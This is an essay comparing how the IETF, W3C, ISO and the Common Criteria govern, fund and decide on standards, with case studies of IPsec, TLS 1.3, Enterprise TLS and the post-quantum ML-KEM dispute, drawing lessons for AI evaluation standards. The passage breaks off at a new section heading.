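# What the records of the IETF, W3C, ISO and Common Criteria suggest for AI evaluation standards

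## How standards bodies work and what an AI evaluation standard is

A technical standard is a published specification that lets people working separately build things that fit together, or judge things by the same criteria. Bolt threads follow standards, and so does the encryption that web browsers use for secure connections. Most standards are voluntary. Engineers write them in committees, largely as part of their jobs, and organisations called standards bodies host the committees and publish the results.

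Four arrangements of this kind have long records in computer security. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that carry internet traffic. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for browsers and web pages. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards organisations, writes standards on subjects ranging from paper sizes to cryptography. The Common Criteria is a set of rules for examining the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, and about thirty governments have agreed to accept one another's certificates under it. The rules descend in part from the "Orange Book", a 1983 US Defense Department manual for grading the security of computer systems.

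Developers, governments and independent groups now want comparable standards for artificial intelligence. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon and whether it deceives the people who run it. Anyone setting up a body to standardise these tests has to decide who can take part, how to resolve disputes and how to fund the work. The older bodies made these decisions decades ago, in different ways, and have had to deal with the consequences.

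### Why firms follow rules they could ignore

A product that doesn't follow shared specifications stops working with other companies' products. For example, a browser that uses a private form of encryption cannot open a bank's website. Shared specifications also spare each firm the cost of designing everything alone. Nottingham (2024), an engineer with long experience of both the IETF and W3C, points out in *Are Internet Standards Competitive or Collaborative?* that the legal reason for standards bodies to exist is to protect cooperation between competitors that competition law might otherwise punish.

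Nobody enforces these standards. The IETF tells newcomers that "in no way does the IETF control, or even patrol, the Internet". Nottingham (2025) argues in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* that the lack of compulsion is useful because it tests every standard, and a standard that nobody implements does not matter.

A voluntary standard can become binding through law. In the European Union, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law behind it. A firm may comply in another way but must then show that it has done so. Purchasing can have the same effect. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules validated against a government standard called FIPS 140, so validation is effectively mandatory for vendors who want to sell them encryption modules. Trade rules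 also encourage the use of ISO standards, since members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

Nottingham thinks legislators often turn to standards too early. If a law names a standard before the market has tried it, the firms the law targets can no longer walk away, and collaboration turns into competition. He also thinks consensus works badly for disputes over values, which engineers have no special competence to settle. He wants policymakers to refer to a standard only after the market has adopted it, though he concedes that this is slow and that a firm can stay out of the work and later protest that it cannot implement the result. He is an insider and may want to keep legislators at a distance, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on his authority.

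### Who gets in, who decides, who pays

| Body | Who may take part | Who decides, and by what rule | Who pays for the organisation | Who pays the participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Working-group chairs judge rough consensus; a steering group approves | Internet Society (about half), meeting fees, sponsors | Mostly employers |
| W3C | Staff of member organisations; invited experts | Groups seek consensus; members review; a council rules on unresolved objections | Mainly members' fees | Mostly employers |
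| ISO | Experts whom national bodies appoint | National bodies vote: two-thirds in favour, no more than a quarter against | National bodies' subscriptions; sales of standards | Mostly employers |
| Common Criteria | Governments that sign the agreement; vendors and laboratories help draft requirements | Government committees set the rules; national schemes certify products | Governments, some of which charge fees | Governments pay officials; vendors pay the laboratories |

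Unlike the others, the IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its mailing list, and everyone takes part as an individual, even if an employer pays them to be there. In 2025 the IETF counted 8,590 participants, 138 active working groups and 208 new RFCs. An RFC ("Request for Comments") is a document in the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its work, and many are not standards.

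*The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), published as RFC 2026, is the basic rulebook, and drafts still follow its procedure in outline. A participant posts an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing. A working group revises it and, once satisfied, recommends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a panel of senior volunteers. The panel announces a last call of at least two weeks, during which anyone may object, and then approves the text or declines to.

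An approved text starts as a Proposed Standard, for which Bradner's rules usually require no working implementation. Advancing to the next level used to require at least two independent implementations that worked together, and any feature that had not worked in at least two had to be removed. The IETF has since dropped that middle level, leaving only Proposed Standard and Internet Standard. Bradner told implementers in 1996 to treat Proposed Standards as immature. In *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft successor with the same title, Salz and Bradner (2026) call them good enough to deploy, which is how the industry already treats them. That draft was still in working group last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page.

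#### Rough consensus and humming

IETF working groups are supposed to decide by rough consensus rather than by voting. In 1992 the internet pioneer Dave Clark told a plenary meeting, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting," and proposed "rough consensus and running code" instead. Participants still repeat the line. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of the idea and defends it on both principled and practical grounds. The practical reason is that the IETF has no membership list, so nobody could say who holds a vote.

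Resnick says consensus exists when nobody has a specific objection left, even if some people would have preferred another design. A chair who asks whether anyone cannot live with option A will hear about real faults, while asking whether everyone is happy with it will mostly bring complaints about taste. Rough consensus allows a working group to proceed when an objector remains unsatisfied, provided the group has understood the objection, weighed it and found a reason to go ahead anyway. If the chair judges that this has happened, the document moves on, and the objector may appeal.

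Resnick tests the rule on two extreme cases. In the first, a hundred people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, however many people support the protocol. In the second, a handful of experts choose a well-understood algorithm over the objections of a colleague whose own algorithm runs especially well on one piece of hardware. The colleague recruits a hundred people to write in, some of them from the sales and marketing department of the colleague's company. The chair asks each of them for a technical reason and gets no reply. The chair may then declare rough consensus with five in favour and a hundred against, though Resnick admits that few chairs would have the courage to do so.

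This is why IETF groups hum. At a meeting, the chair may ask people who favour a proposal to hum, then people who oppose it. A show of hands would give much the same information, but it would suggest that the numbers count. The hum is meant only to help the chair decide where to start the discussion, and the order and wording of the questions can change how many people join in. Resnick also complains that chairs increasingly treat the louder hum as the decision, and that much of what the IETF does has become hard to tell from voting. His document is advisory, so it is better evidence of what the IETF means by consensus than of what happens at every meeting.

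The method relies heavily on the chair, and the IETF notes in its guide to meetings that the people who write the protocols and lead the groups often work for equipment and software vendors.

#### The money behind the IETF

IETF Administration LLC's *Statement of Activity* for 2025 shows an annual budget with $13.6 million in revenue. The largest share is $7.3 million in cash from the Internet Society, a non-profit that gets most of its income from the registry for .org web addresses. The budget also includes $2.5 million from registration fees and $1.6 million from sponsors. The IETF (2024) announced that the Internet Society has committed a total of $47.1 million for 2024 to 2029.

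None of this covers the engineers' time. In an IETF survey after the November 2025 meeting in Montreal, 158 of the 233 people who answered a question on funding named their employer as the main source. They were a small, self-selected sample of the roughly 1,600 people registered, but the wider community survey is consistent with their answers. In that survey, the IETF (2026) found that 64% of the community are corporate employees. Respondents also rated statements about working groups, and for the fourth year running they gave the lowest rating to the statement that people contribute as individuals, without representing their employers.

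Meeting fees keep few people out of the IETF. According to the IETF (2026) plenary figures, 397 people, or 59% of remote attendees, used fee waivers at the July 2026 meeting. Time is a bigger barrier. Regular participants spend a median of six hours a week on IETF work, and every group in the community survey complained most about the reading.

#### W3C, ISO and the Common Criteria

W3C is a consortium of organisations, which pay a membership fee based on their revenue, type and home country. According to W3C's *Membership Fees* page for April 2026, a small company in India would pay $1,905 a year, a non-profit in the United States $7,900 and a large company in France €59,500. Under W3C's *Process Document* (2023), every member has one representative on the Advisory Committee, whatever its fee. This equality matters less in the working groups that draft the standards, where large companies,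 particularly American and European ones, predominate.

W3C members review a proposed group's charter before work begins. The group then drafts, takes comments from members and the public, and has to show that implementations exist and work together before the Advisory Committee reviews the text. W3C's *Process Document* (2020) already contained this sequence. Under the current process, in force since 18 August 2025, the committee's review comes one stage earlier. W3C (2025) notes that these reviews are "technically not votes". Anyone who cannot accept a decision may file a Formal Objection. W3C explains that its staff try to broker a settlement and that the W3C Council decides if they fail. Most of the Council's members hold elected seats on W3C's two standing boards. Until 2023 the Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, made the final decision. W3C lists one objection that the Council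 overruled, about a reference to an ISO document in a specification for digital credentials, and one that it upheld, against declaring an interface for making phones vibrate obsolete.

ISO counts votes. Its members are national bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. These bodies appoint experts to the working groups, who are supposed to act in a personal capacity, though their employers usually pay them and a multinational company can have staff on several countries' lists. A project goes through a proposal, a working draft, a committee draft, an enquiry ballot open to all national bodies, sometimes a final approval ballot, and publication. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, and it also sets numerical thresholds for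 ballots.

A draft passes the enquiry ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (national bodies that have signed up to work on that committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If thirty participating members vote, 21 for and nine against, the draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but fails the second because 30% are against. If ten more countries, none of which has worked on the committee, also vote yes, the share against falls to 22.5% and the draft passes.

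ISO lives on its members' subscriptions and on selling copies of its standards, whereas the IETF and W3C publish theirs free of charge.

Government security agencies run the Common Criteria and maintain its rulebook, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408. Several of the participating governments license commercial laboratories to examine products, and the vendor pays the laboratory.

### Three factors and a way of keeping score

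The differences in the table reflect three factors: membership, the decision rule and funding. Membership covers who may take part and who actually does, which can differ even in a formally open body. The decision rule covers what a text needs to pass, who decides whether it has passed, and whether the losing side can appeal. Funding covers at least the organisation's budget and the participants' salaries, and also who pays the tester where products are tested.

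The security outcome is how well the standard, or the products that people built to it, held up. The first measure is the flaws that people found. A flaw in the specification affects everyone who follows it faithfully, while a programming error affects only the users of one product. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, was a programming error; the protocol was sound. The next measure is time to repair. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, dates from 1997. Cryptographers published a practical attack on it in 2001, but the full replacement standard arrived only in 2004.

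The last measure, deployment, is easy to forget. DNSSEC, an IETF design that lets a computer check that the answer to a web-address lookup is genuine, has existed since the 1990s, but the great majority of .com addresses still don't use it. However good a standard is, it gives no protection where it isn't used. Counting flaws can also mislead, because researchers find more of them where they look harder. A design with no known flaws may be sound, or it may be one that no one has tried to attack.

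### A protocol, a way of testing, and a test

People use the word "standard" for things that work quite differently, and according to one argument, AI firms draw on the authority the word carries. A protocol standard, such as TLS 1.3, the IETF's current specification for encrypted web connections, defines how machines interact. Some mistakes in implementing TLS 1.3 show up immediately because the connection fails.

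A testing standard sets out how to examine something. The Common Criteria, for example, specifies what a laboratory must examine and how deeply, but doesn't include a verdict on any particular firewall. Two laboratories could interpret it differently, and no malfunction would reveal the disagreement. A test is a single examination, such as one laboratory's evaluation of one firewall. In AI, the most common form of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark is easily taken for a standard because it is public and many people use it, but it is a standard only through widespread use, and no standards body had to agree that its questions were the right ones.

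An AI evaluation standard could take several forms. It could resemble a protocol, such as a common file format for records of test runs, so that an outside evaluator can open a developer's results and score them again. It could be a testing standard, such as a rule that anyone checking a model for dangerous knowledge of pathogens must also test a version without its trained refusals, and must report how many attempts the model had at each question. The number of attempts matters because two evaluators can ask the same model the same questions and publish different scores if one allows ten attempts and the other allows one. Or it could be a test that a body has adopted as its own, such as AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons uses to grade chatbots on their answers to hazardous requests.

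ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. People often mistake it for an AI evaluation standard, but an auditor can certify a company against it without running any tests on a model.

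## IPsec and TLS 1.3 at the IETF

The IETF wrote both IPsec and TLS 1.3 in open working groups that decided by rough consensus. Two cryptographers who reviewed IPsec a few months after its publication in 1998 called it a great disappointment. TLS 1.3 went through four years of outside analysis before the IETF published it in 2018 as RFC 8446, and it has held up well since. The IETF's formal rules hardly changed in those twenty years, so most of the difference in outcome must come from who took part and how they worked.

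### What the critics found in IPsec

Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header for addresses and a payload for content. IPsec protects these packets. It can encrypt them, authenticate them (so that the receiver can check who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way), or do both, without changes to the programs that send the data. Companies mostly use it for virtual private networks, which join two offices or connect a laptop to the office over the public internet.

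The best-known criticism of IPsec is Ferguson and Schneier's *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (2003). The two cryptographers, then at the security firm Counterpane, evaluated the protocol in February 1999 at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The version on Schneier's website dates from December 2003. Their main complaint was that IPsec had too many options.

IPsec contains two protocols. The Authentication Header (AH) only authenticates, while the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) can encrypt, authenticate or do both. Each protocol runs in two modes. Transport mode keeps the packet's original header, and tunnel mode wraps the whole packet in a new one. Two machines that only want to authenticate their traffic can therefore do it in four ways, and Ferguson and Schneier thought the differences between them were minor. They argued that tunnel mode could do everything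 transport mode did if each packet carried a few extra bytes, and that a simple compression scheme would recover most of those bytes. Because they saw no purpose for AH without transport mode, they recommended dropping both and making ESP authenticate every packet, so that the only remaining choice was whether to encrypt.

They supported this with arithmetic. A system with *n* yes-or-no options has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of options that might interact badly, and 2ⁿ possible configurations. Ten options give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. Twenty give 190 pairs and more than a million configurations, too many for any reviewer to check one by one. They conceded that real systems are somewhat easier to review, because designers can separate some options so that they never affect each other, but they didn't think IPsec's designers had managed this.

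One flaw they found shows how an option can become a weakness. Before two machines exchange data, they use a companion protocol, IKE, to agree on keys and settings. The first machine sends a list of acceptable settings in order of preference, and the second picks one. IKE's authentication did not cover the second machine's answer. An attacker in the middle could therefore replace the answer with the weakest entry on the list, wait for the first machine to start using a short key, and find that key by trying every possibility. The attacker could then pose as the second machine and set up new connections at full strength.

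Ferguson and Schneier blamed the committee process. They argued that committees add features to satisfy factions, which is bad in any standard but disastrous in a security standard, where one weak part can undo the rest. Their first lesson was "Cryptographic protocols should not be developed by a committee." They preferred the process that NIST, the US standards agency, was then using to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a new encryption algorithm. Small teams each submitted a complete design, everyone attacked the designs in public, and NIST would pick one without mixing them. In a footnote, they imagined a committee instead combining the best parts of each candidate until everybody was "equally unhappy".

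The AES contest worked well, but the comparison makes Ferguson and Schneier's case for designing protocols by contest look stronger than it is. Both belonged to the team that designed Twofish, one of the five finalists. It is also much easier to hold a contest for a cipher than for a network protocol. A cipher has one job, and NIST could state the requirements in advance, whereas IPsec had to suit firewalls, laptops and routers from competing manufacturers. Ferguson and Schneier themselves said that nobody had written down what IPsec was supposed to achieve, so somebody would have had to settle that before a contest. They still called IPsec the best protocol of its kind and recommended using it rather than leaving a network unprotected.

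### The designers' reply

Stephen Kent, who co-wrote the core IPsec documents, annotated a draft of the review and rejected much of it. He argued that a protocol is too complex only if something simpler could meet the same requirements, and that the critics had not stated any requirements. The two modes met different networking needs. AH let a computer inside a protected site prove its identity to the site's gateway without giving the gateway a key to read the traffic. Encryption without authentication could make sense for voice calls over a wireless link, where the authentication field's twelve bytes matter and the application may run its own checks.

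Kent also conceded some points that support the critics' account of committees better than the critics' own evidence does. One needless option had survived because an engineer at Sun Microsystems was adamant about it. The standard included a check for weak keys because people who didn't understand the cryptography had been loud and persistent. Its only mandatory cipher was DES, whose key was already too short to be safe, because vendors could not then get US permission to export the stronger triple DES. Rough consensus lets a chair set aside an objection that has no technical merit, but in these cases the group gave way to stubborn participants or to what their employers could legally sell.

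Attacks published in 2006 undermined Kent's position on encryption without authentication. Cryptographers carried them out against the Linux version of IPsec and recovered the complete contents of the packets. The attacks worked even where a higher-level protocol checked the data for tampering, which was the situation Kent had relied on.

The critics were wrong on an equally important point, the order of encryption and authentication. ESP encrypts a packet and then authenticates the encrypted text. Ferguson and Schneier wanted authentication to come first, as in SSL, the forerunner of TLS. That order caused TLS a decade of trouble, and Degabriele and Paterson (2010), in *On the (In)Security of IPsec in MAC-then-Encrypt Configurations*, attacked IPsec set-ups that used it. The committee's choice was safer. However, Degabriele and Paterson also confirmed the critics' complaint about options.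 Eleven years after the review, an administrator still had to choose among many combinations, with very little guidance from the standards and no systematic analysis of which ones were secure.

Participants disagree about whether the committee was to blame. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher who worked on IPsec, says in a mailing-list post, *Monoculture* (Bellovin, 2003), that the group lacked knowledge that later became routine. He led the effort to remove sequence numbers, which let a receiver spot a repeated packet, because nobody could explain what harm a repeat would do. He then found several attacks that were possible without them and led the effort to put them back. Simpson (2018), in *IKE/ISAKMP/IPsec complexity by design*, denies that a committee originally designed IPsec and credits himself and a few colleagues. He says the IETF refused to publish their stronger proposals. John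 Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, alleges that people tied to the NSA pushed the work towards weakness and complexity. His allegation rests on his own recollection, and the NSA also commissioned the review that criticised the complexity.

The IETF eventually did some of what the critics wanted. *Key Exchange in IPSec*, by Perlman and Kaufman, reported the same criticism about too many ways of doing one thing and proposed improvements to IKE, and Kaufman went on to edit its replacement. The new documents, which Paterson's *A Cryptographic Tour of the IPsec Standards* (2006) introduced to a wider audience, came out at the end of 2005. They made AH optional, no longer required products to support encryption without authentication, and reduced IKE's several opening exchanges to one. The repair took seven years, a long time for a security standard. Even so, the IPsec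 developer Paul Wouters claimed in 2018 that nobody had broken ESP or IKE as protocols in 25 years. Simpson disputed this, citing a paper from the previous month. Wouters's claim is too strong if it includes the weak configurations, but in the recommended ones IPsec has done much better than Ferguson and Schneier predicted.

### How the TLS group changed its method

TLS began as SSL, which Netscape released in 1995 to protect web traffic. The IETF took over the protocol and published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, divide this history into two periods, and van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, continues it to the last drafts of TLS 1.3. Paterson had found some of the attacks on the earlier versions and van der Merwe helped to analyse TLS 1.3, so their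 praise for the new standardisation method is partly praise for their own community.

They call the old cycle "design, release, break, patch". For example, TLS used to authenticate each message, pad it to a fixed block length, and then encrypt it. The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay discovered that a server reacted differently to bad padding and to a bad authentication code, and that an attacker could use the difference to work out the hidden text piece by piece. The group responded in TLS 1.1 by making the two cases take nearly the same time. It knew that a small difference remained but believed that nobody could exploit it. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited it, and the proper repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL alone.

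Working around one flaw could expose websites to another. In 2011 the BEAST attack exploited a weakness in TLS 1.0 that a cryptographer had first noticed in 1995. Many websites avoided it by switching to the cipher RC4, which had known statistical flaws. Researchers then turned those flaws into attacks, and the IETF banned RC4 from TLS in 2015. According to van der Merwe, the wider TLS community seemed to need a working attack before it would replace a doubtful design. Researchers had little reason to speed this up, since they gained the most from breaking something that millions of people already used.

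The group began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and asked academics to attack the drafts. Before adding any features, it removed compression, RC4 and the troublesome padding scheme. Later drafts dropped renegotiation, which had let the two sides change the terms of a connection halfway through and had caused a serious flaw in 2009. In 2015 the cryptographer Peter Gutmann was still citing the Ferguson and Schneier lesson against TLS, and in *open questions in secure protocol design?* (Gutmann, 2015) he put the number of its cipher suites (approved combinations of algorithms) at around 400. TLS 1.3 defines five, which shows that a committee can remove options when its members want to.

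The new design did borrow from the contest model. Its cryptographic core came largely from OPTLS, a protocol by Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee, who supplied their own security analysis. The group then adapted it for practical use. In one version, a server would have signed a long-term key once and reused it. Anyone who briefly gained access to the server's signing function could then have produced a credential for impersonating the server long afterwards. The group made the server sign afresh for every connection, which takes more computing but limits the damage.

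#### An attack found in time

The analysts worked in two main ways. Some proved mathematically that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues (2017) did this for successive drafts in *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol Candidates*, and they credit the open process with making the work possible before adoption. Others assumed the encryption was unbreakable and used a computer to search for ways to abuse the order and combination of messages. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled the tenth draft this way in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, using a tool called Tamarin.

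The tenth draft passed. But the group was planning to let a server ask for a client's identity after the connection had started, and Cremers and colleagues added this feature to their model. They found that an attacker could use it to impersonate a client.

Suppose Alice's computer connects to an attacker's server while the attacker separately connects to Alice's bank. TLS lets two parties resume an earlier session using a stored key and a label for that key. The attacker arranges for both resumed connections to use the same label and the same random values, so the record of messages looks identical on both even though the stored keys differ. When the bank asks the attacker for proof of identity, the attacker passes the request to Alice, and her computer signs the record. The attacker forwards the signature, and the bank accepts the attacker as Alice. Cremers and colleagues reported this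 attack to the working group. The eleventh draft, the first to include the feature officially, prevented the attack by making the signature cover values that depend on the stored key, so a signature from one connection is not valid on the other.

This attack was closely related to one that broke client authentication in TLS 1.2 in 2014, when the protocol had been in use for six years. This time the repair took one draft and no deployed system had to change, which is the best single piece of evidence that the new method worked.

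The Internet Society hosted the "TLS Ready or Not?" workshop in February 2016, just before the twelfth draft of TLS 1.3. Analysts presented results there and argued with the working group about simplifications. A smaller meeting followed in May and another workshop in 2017. Van der Merwe points out that researchers still published papers from this work at leading conferences, mostly with positive results about TLS 1.3, so the change did not hurt them professionally.

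Proofs cover only what the analysts put into their models. At about the same time as Cremers and colleagues, another team declared the tenth draft secure. It missed the impersonation attack, presumably because the feature the attack relied on was not yet in the text. An analysis of the eighteenth draft described how an attacker could replay data that a client sends in its first message to save time. The group kept this shortcut and added warnings. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that a machine that shares a secret key with another can, in some set-ups, be tricked into talking to itself. The earlier proofs had assumed that each such key belonged to one client and one server. These problems are modest compared with those of earlier versions.

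### The banks and the monitoring boxes

The group's decision to remove features hurt some users. In older versions of TLS, a browser could choose a secret and send it encrypted under the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone with a copy of the server's private key could decrypt recorded traffic, even years later. TLS 1.3 dropped this method. In its ordinary handshake, both sides create temporary Diffie-Hellman keys for each connection and then discard them, so stealing the server's long-term key does not expose old traffic, a property called forward secrecy.

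Banks and other large organisations had built their internal monitoring on the old method. They gave copies of their servers' keys to devices on the network, which read a copy of the traffic to look for intruders, fraud and faults. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*, notes from a university seminar, includes the argument that such monitoring is indispensable in some industries and that losing it could slow the adoption of TLS 1.3. It also covers a September 2016 email exchange in which Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US banking association, asked the working group to keep the old method. Paterson refused bluntly and noted that Kennedy was late. The group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed the method about a dozen drafts earlier.

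The supporters then made more careful proposals. In July 2017 a group that included the cryptographer Matthew Green suggested that servers inside a data centre reuse one Diffie-Hellman key and share it with the monitoring devices. Critics replied that nothing would confine the technique to data centres, and that a government could order a public website to use it without visitors noticing. They added that banks could keep TLS 1.2 on their internal networks, or collect each connection's keys at the server. A second proposal met part of the objection by requiring the client to agree. The TLS working group discussed it in London in March 2018, and the chairs found no consensus to adopt it.

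Under rough consensus, a lack of agreement can stop a group from making a change, or from reversing it later. When the group removed the old key exchange in 2014, hardly any banks were there to object. The banks later needed consensus to restore something like it, and determined opposition was enough to stop them. The IETF's openness didn't help the banks in 2014 because they weren't following the work.

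#### What ETSI could and couldn't give them

The supporters took the idea to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a body with fee-paying members that the EU recognises as a standards organisation. In late 2018 its cybersecurity committee published a specification called Enterprise TLS (eTLS), in which the server uses the same Diffie-Hellman key for many connections and a key manager gives copies to approved monitoring devices. The server's certificate is supposed to carry a notice that a third party may be able to read the traffic, but an ordinary browser ignores the notice and connects as usual.

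ETSI's document gave equipment makers a common way to distribute the keys and gave buyers a published specification to cite. But it could not change RFC 8446, and it did not carry the approval of the people who maintain TLS. The IETF objected to the use of the name, and in 2019 ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities added it that year because it lacks per-session forward secrecy. There are few public signs that anyone uses it.

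The IETF's refusal also had limited effect. A server that reuses its key still appears to the client to be using valid TLS 1.3, unless the client compares several connections and notices the same public value. Any bank could have reused keys without anyone's permission. The argument was therefore about whether the IETF would endorse the practice by describing it as normal in a specification that everybody trusts. An open body can withhold its endorsement, but it can't stop a rejected idea from reaching a second body with different members, whose document may look equally official to a buyer who doesn't know the history.

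### Did the method make the difference?

Another explanation for the success of TLS 1.3 is that cryptography had advanced. IPsec's designers worked in the 1990s, when even experts misjudged short protocols. Bellovin cites a 1978 protocol with a flaw that took eighteen years to find, although the flawed part was only three lines long. Tamarin did not exist until 2012. TLS had long been hard to prove secure, which Krawczyk, Paterson and Wee (2013), in *On the Security of the TLS Protocol*, attribute partly to its complexity and flexibility. Van der Merwe largely accepts this explanation, writing that better tools perhaps even enabled the collaboration, and that the old cycle was understandable without them.

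But better tools help only if somebody applies them in time. WPA3, the current security scheme for Wi-Fi, came out in 2018, the same year as TLS 1.3. Its developer, the Wi-Fi Alliance, is an industry consortium that develops specifications among its members. Within a year, Mathy Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen had published attacks on WPA3's handshake and argued that a more open process would have avoided them. Both groups had the same science available. The TLS group also made its protocol easier to analyse by separating the part that agrees on keys from the part that uses them. The lack of this separation had caused problems for proofs of earlier versions, and better tools alone would not have fixed that.

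The other explanation, which accounts for much of the deployment, is that a few companies controlled both ends of the connection. Browser makers and large website operators could deploy TLS 1.3 quickly, while IPsec depended on many equipment vendors and on administrators who had to configure it by hand. Google had built its own faster protocol in 2013, which put pressure on the group, and TLS 1.3 cut the set-up from two round trips to one, so the firms had a commercial reason to adopt it. They could also test drafts on their own users. When some network equipment broke the new connections, the group made the opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2. By 2024 about 70% of the popular websites in one regular survey supported TLS 1.3.

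The small number of browser makers accounts for less of the security. There were just as few in 2008, when TLS 1.2 came out, yet the leading browsers took about five years to switch it on, and the old, reactive cycle continued throughout. The firms did pay for some of the scrutiny. Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 specification, worked at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and took on research students as interns. Van der Merwe interned there twice, and Scott (2017) credits an internship under Rescorla with leading to the Tamarin collaboration. So two of the four people who found the impersonation attack had worked for the standard's editor. British public research money paid for van der Merwe's doctorate, and the IETF's own budget paid for neither the internships nor the doctorate.

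## The dispute over post-quantum key exchange at the IETF

The working group that wrote TLS 1.3 spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing over a nine-page draft by Deirdre Connolly, one of the group's three chairs. The draft specified how to agree on TLS keys using only ML-KEM, a new algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers. Opponents wanted ML-KEM used only in combination with the older method. The other two chairs found rough consensus to adopt the draft, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein contested that finding for more than a year. Bernstein has a stake in the outcome because he designed X25519, the older half of the most common combination, and helped design competitors to ML-KEM. The agencies and vendors on the other side also have a stake.

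### One algorithm or two

TLS 1.3 normally uses elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman for key exchange, which a large quantum computer could break. An eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. NIST therefore held a public contest for replacements and published ML-KEM as a standard in August 2024.

A hybrid key exchange runs both a traditional method and a post-quantum one, such as ML-KEM, and combines their secrets into one key, so an attacker has to break both. With ML-KEM alone, a mathematical advance that let an ordinary laptop break it would expose every recorded connection.

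*Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) cites SIKE, another quantum-resistant candidate. A 2019 experiment protected tens of millions of real connections with SIKE and an elliptic-curve method together. Cryptographers broke SIKE in 2022, and a later attack takes 11 seconds on its larger keys. Only the elliptic-curve method kept that traffic safe from attackers without quantum computers. Bernstein also counts breaks in 48% of the 69 designs that entered the first round of NIST's contest. That figure overstates the risk to ML-KEM, which survived the whole contest and rests on different mathematics from SIKE. But years of expert scrutiny had failed to find the weakness in SIKE, which NIST had just advanced to a fourth round when the attack appeared.

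Supporters of ML-KEM alone reply that nobody has found a flaw in it, that one algorithm is simpler to maintain than two, and that the older algorithm in the hybrid will be useless once large quantum computers exist. Using ML-KEM alone saves little data, since the client sends 1,184 bytes of key material instead of the 1,216 it sends for the most common hybrid at the same strength. Andrey Jivsov, an opponent, argued that software already supports the hybrid, so a standalone option means more code.

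In the discussion that Salowey (2025) closed in *WG Last Call*, John Mattsson of Ericsson made a better technical case for publishing standalone ML-KEM. Some old network equipment drops a connection whose opening message doesn't fit in one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM, at 800 bytes, fits, and the group had no hybrid of that size. A hybrid would also fit, at only 832 bytes. Mattsson said he would want one if the group refused to publish the standalone version, but warned that it would take years to reach widely used software.

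Formal analysis didn't settle the argument. Nadim Kobeissi extended a computer model of TLS 1.3 to cover both options, and the chairs cited his work as evidence that TLS remains secure with ML-KEM in place of Diffie-Hellman if ML-KEM is sound, and that a hybrid remains secure if one of its two components fails. Kobeissi still opposed publication because users of standalone ML-KEM would lose the hybrid's protection.

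### What the NSA wants to buy

The NSA sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems. Connolly said when she posted her first version in March 2024 that hybrids were at best a "maybe" under those rules and that she expected demand for ML-KEM alone. In June 2024, an NSA employee wrote that the agency did not anticipate supporting hybrids in those systems, and in 2025 Mike Jenkins, also of the NSA, said the agency was looking for products with standalone ML-KEM. A Cisco employee told the TLS list that customers wanted such products, that Cisco would build them, and that he was "essentially just asking for code points", the registry numbers that two machines use to identify a method.

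Bernstein calls this an attempt to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography. He cites 2013 press reports that the NSA spent $250 million a year on a programme that aimed to make commercial products exploitable and to influence standards, and he points to Dual EC, a random-number standard with a back door. He also argues that the agency can buy whatever it likes without an RFC, so the RFC would mainly affect everyone else. This history is a good reason to scrutinise the NSA's preferences, but it isn't evidence of a weakness in ML-KEM, which a mostly European team designed.

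Bernstein's other example, an NSA programme that requires two independent layers of encryption, is weaker. The programme's stated purpose is to guard against a fault in a single implementation rather than a break in the mathematics.

Paul Wouters, the IPsec developer, was then the TLS group's Area Director, the steering group member who oversaw it. In a review for the IETF (2025), he argued that the demand went well beyond the US government, because other governments and certification bodies had come to rely on NIST's contest. However, government buyers differ in what they want, and the French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend hybrids.

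### Two counts of the same messages

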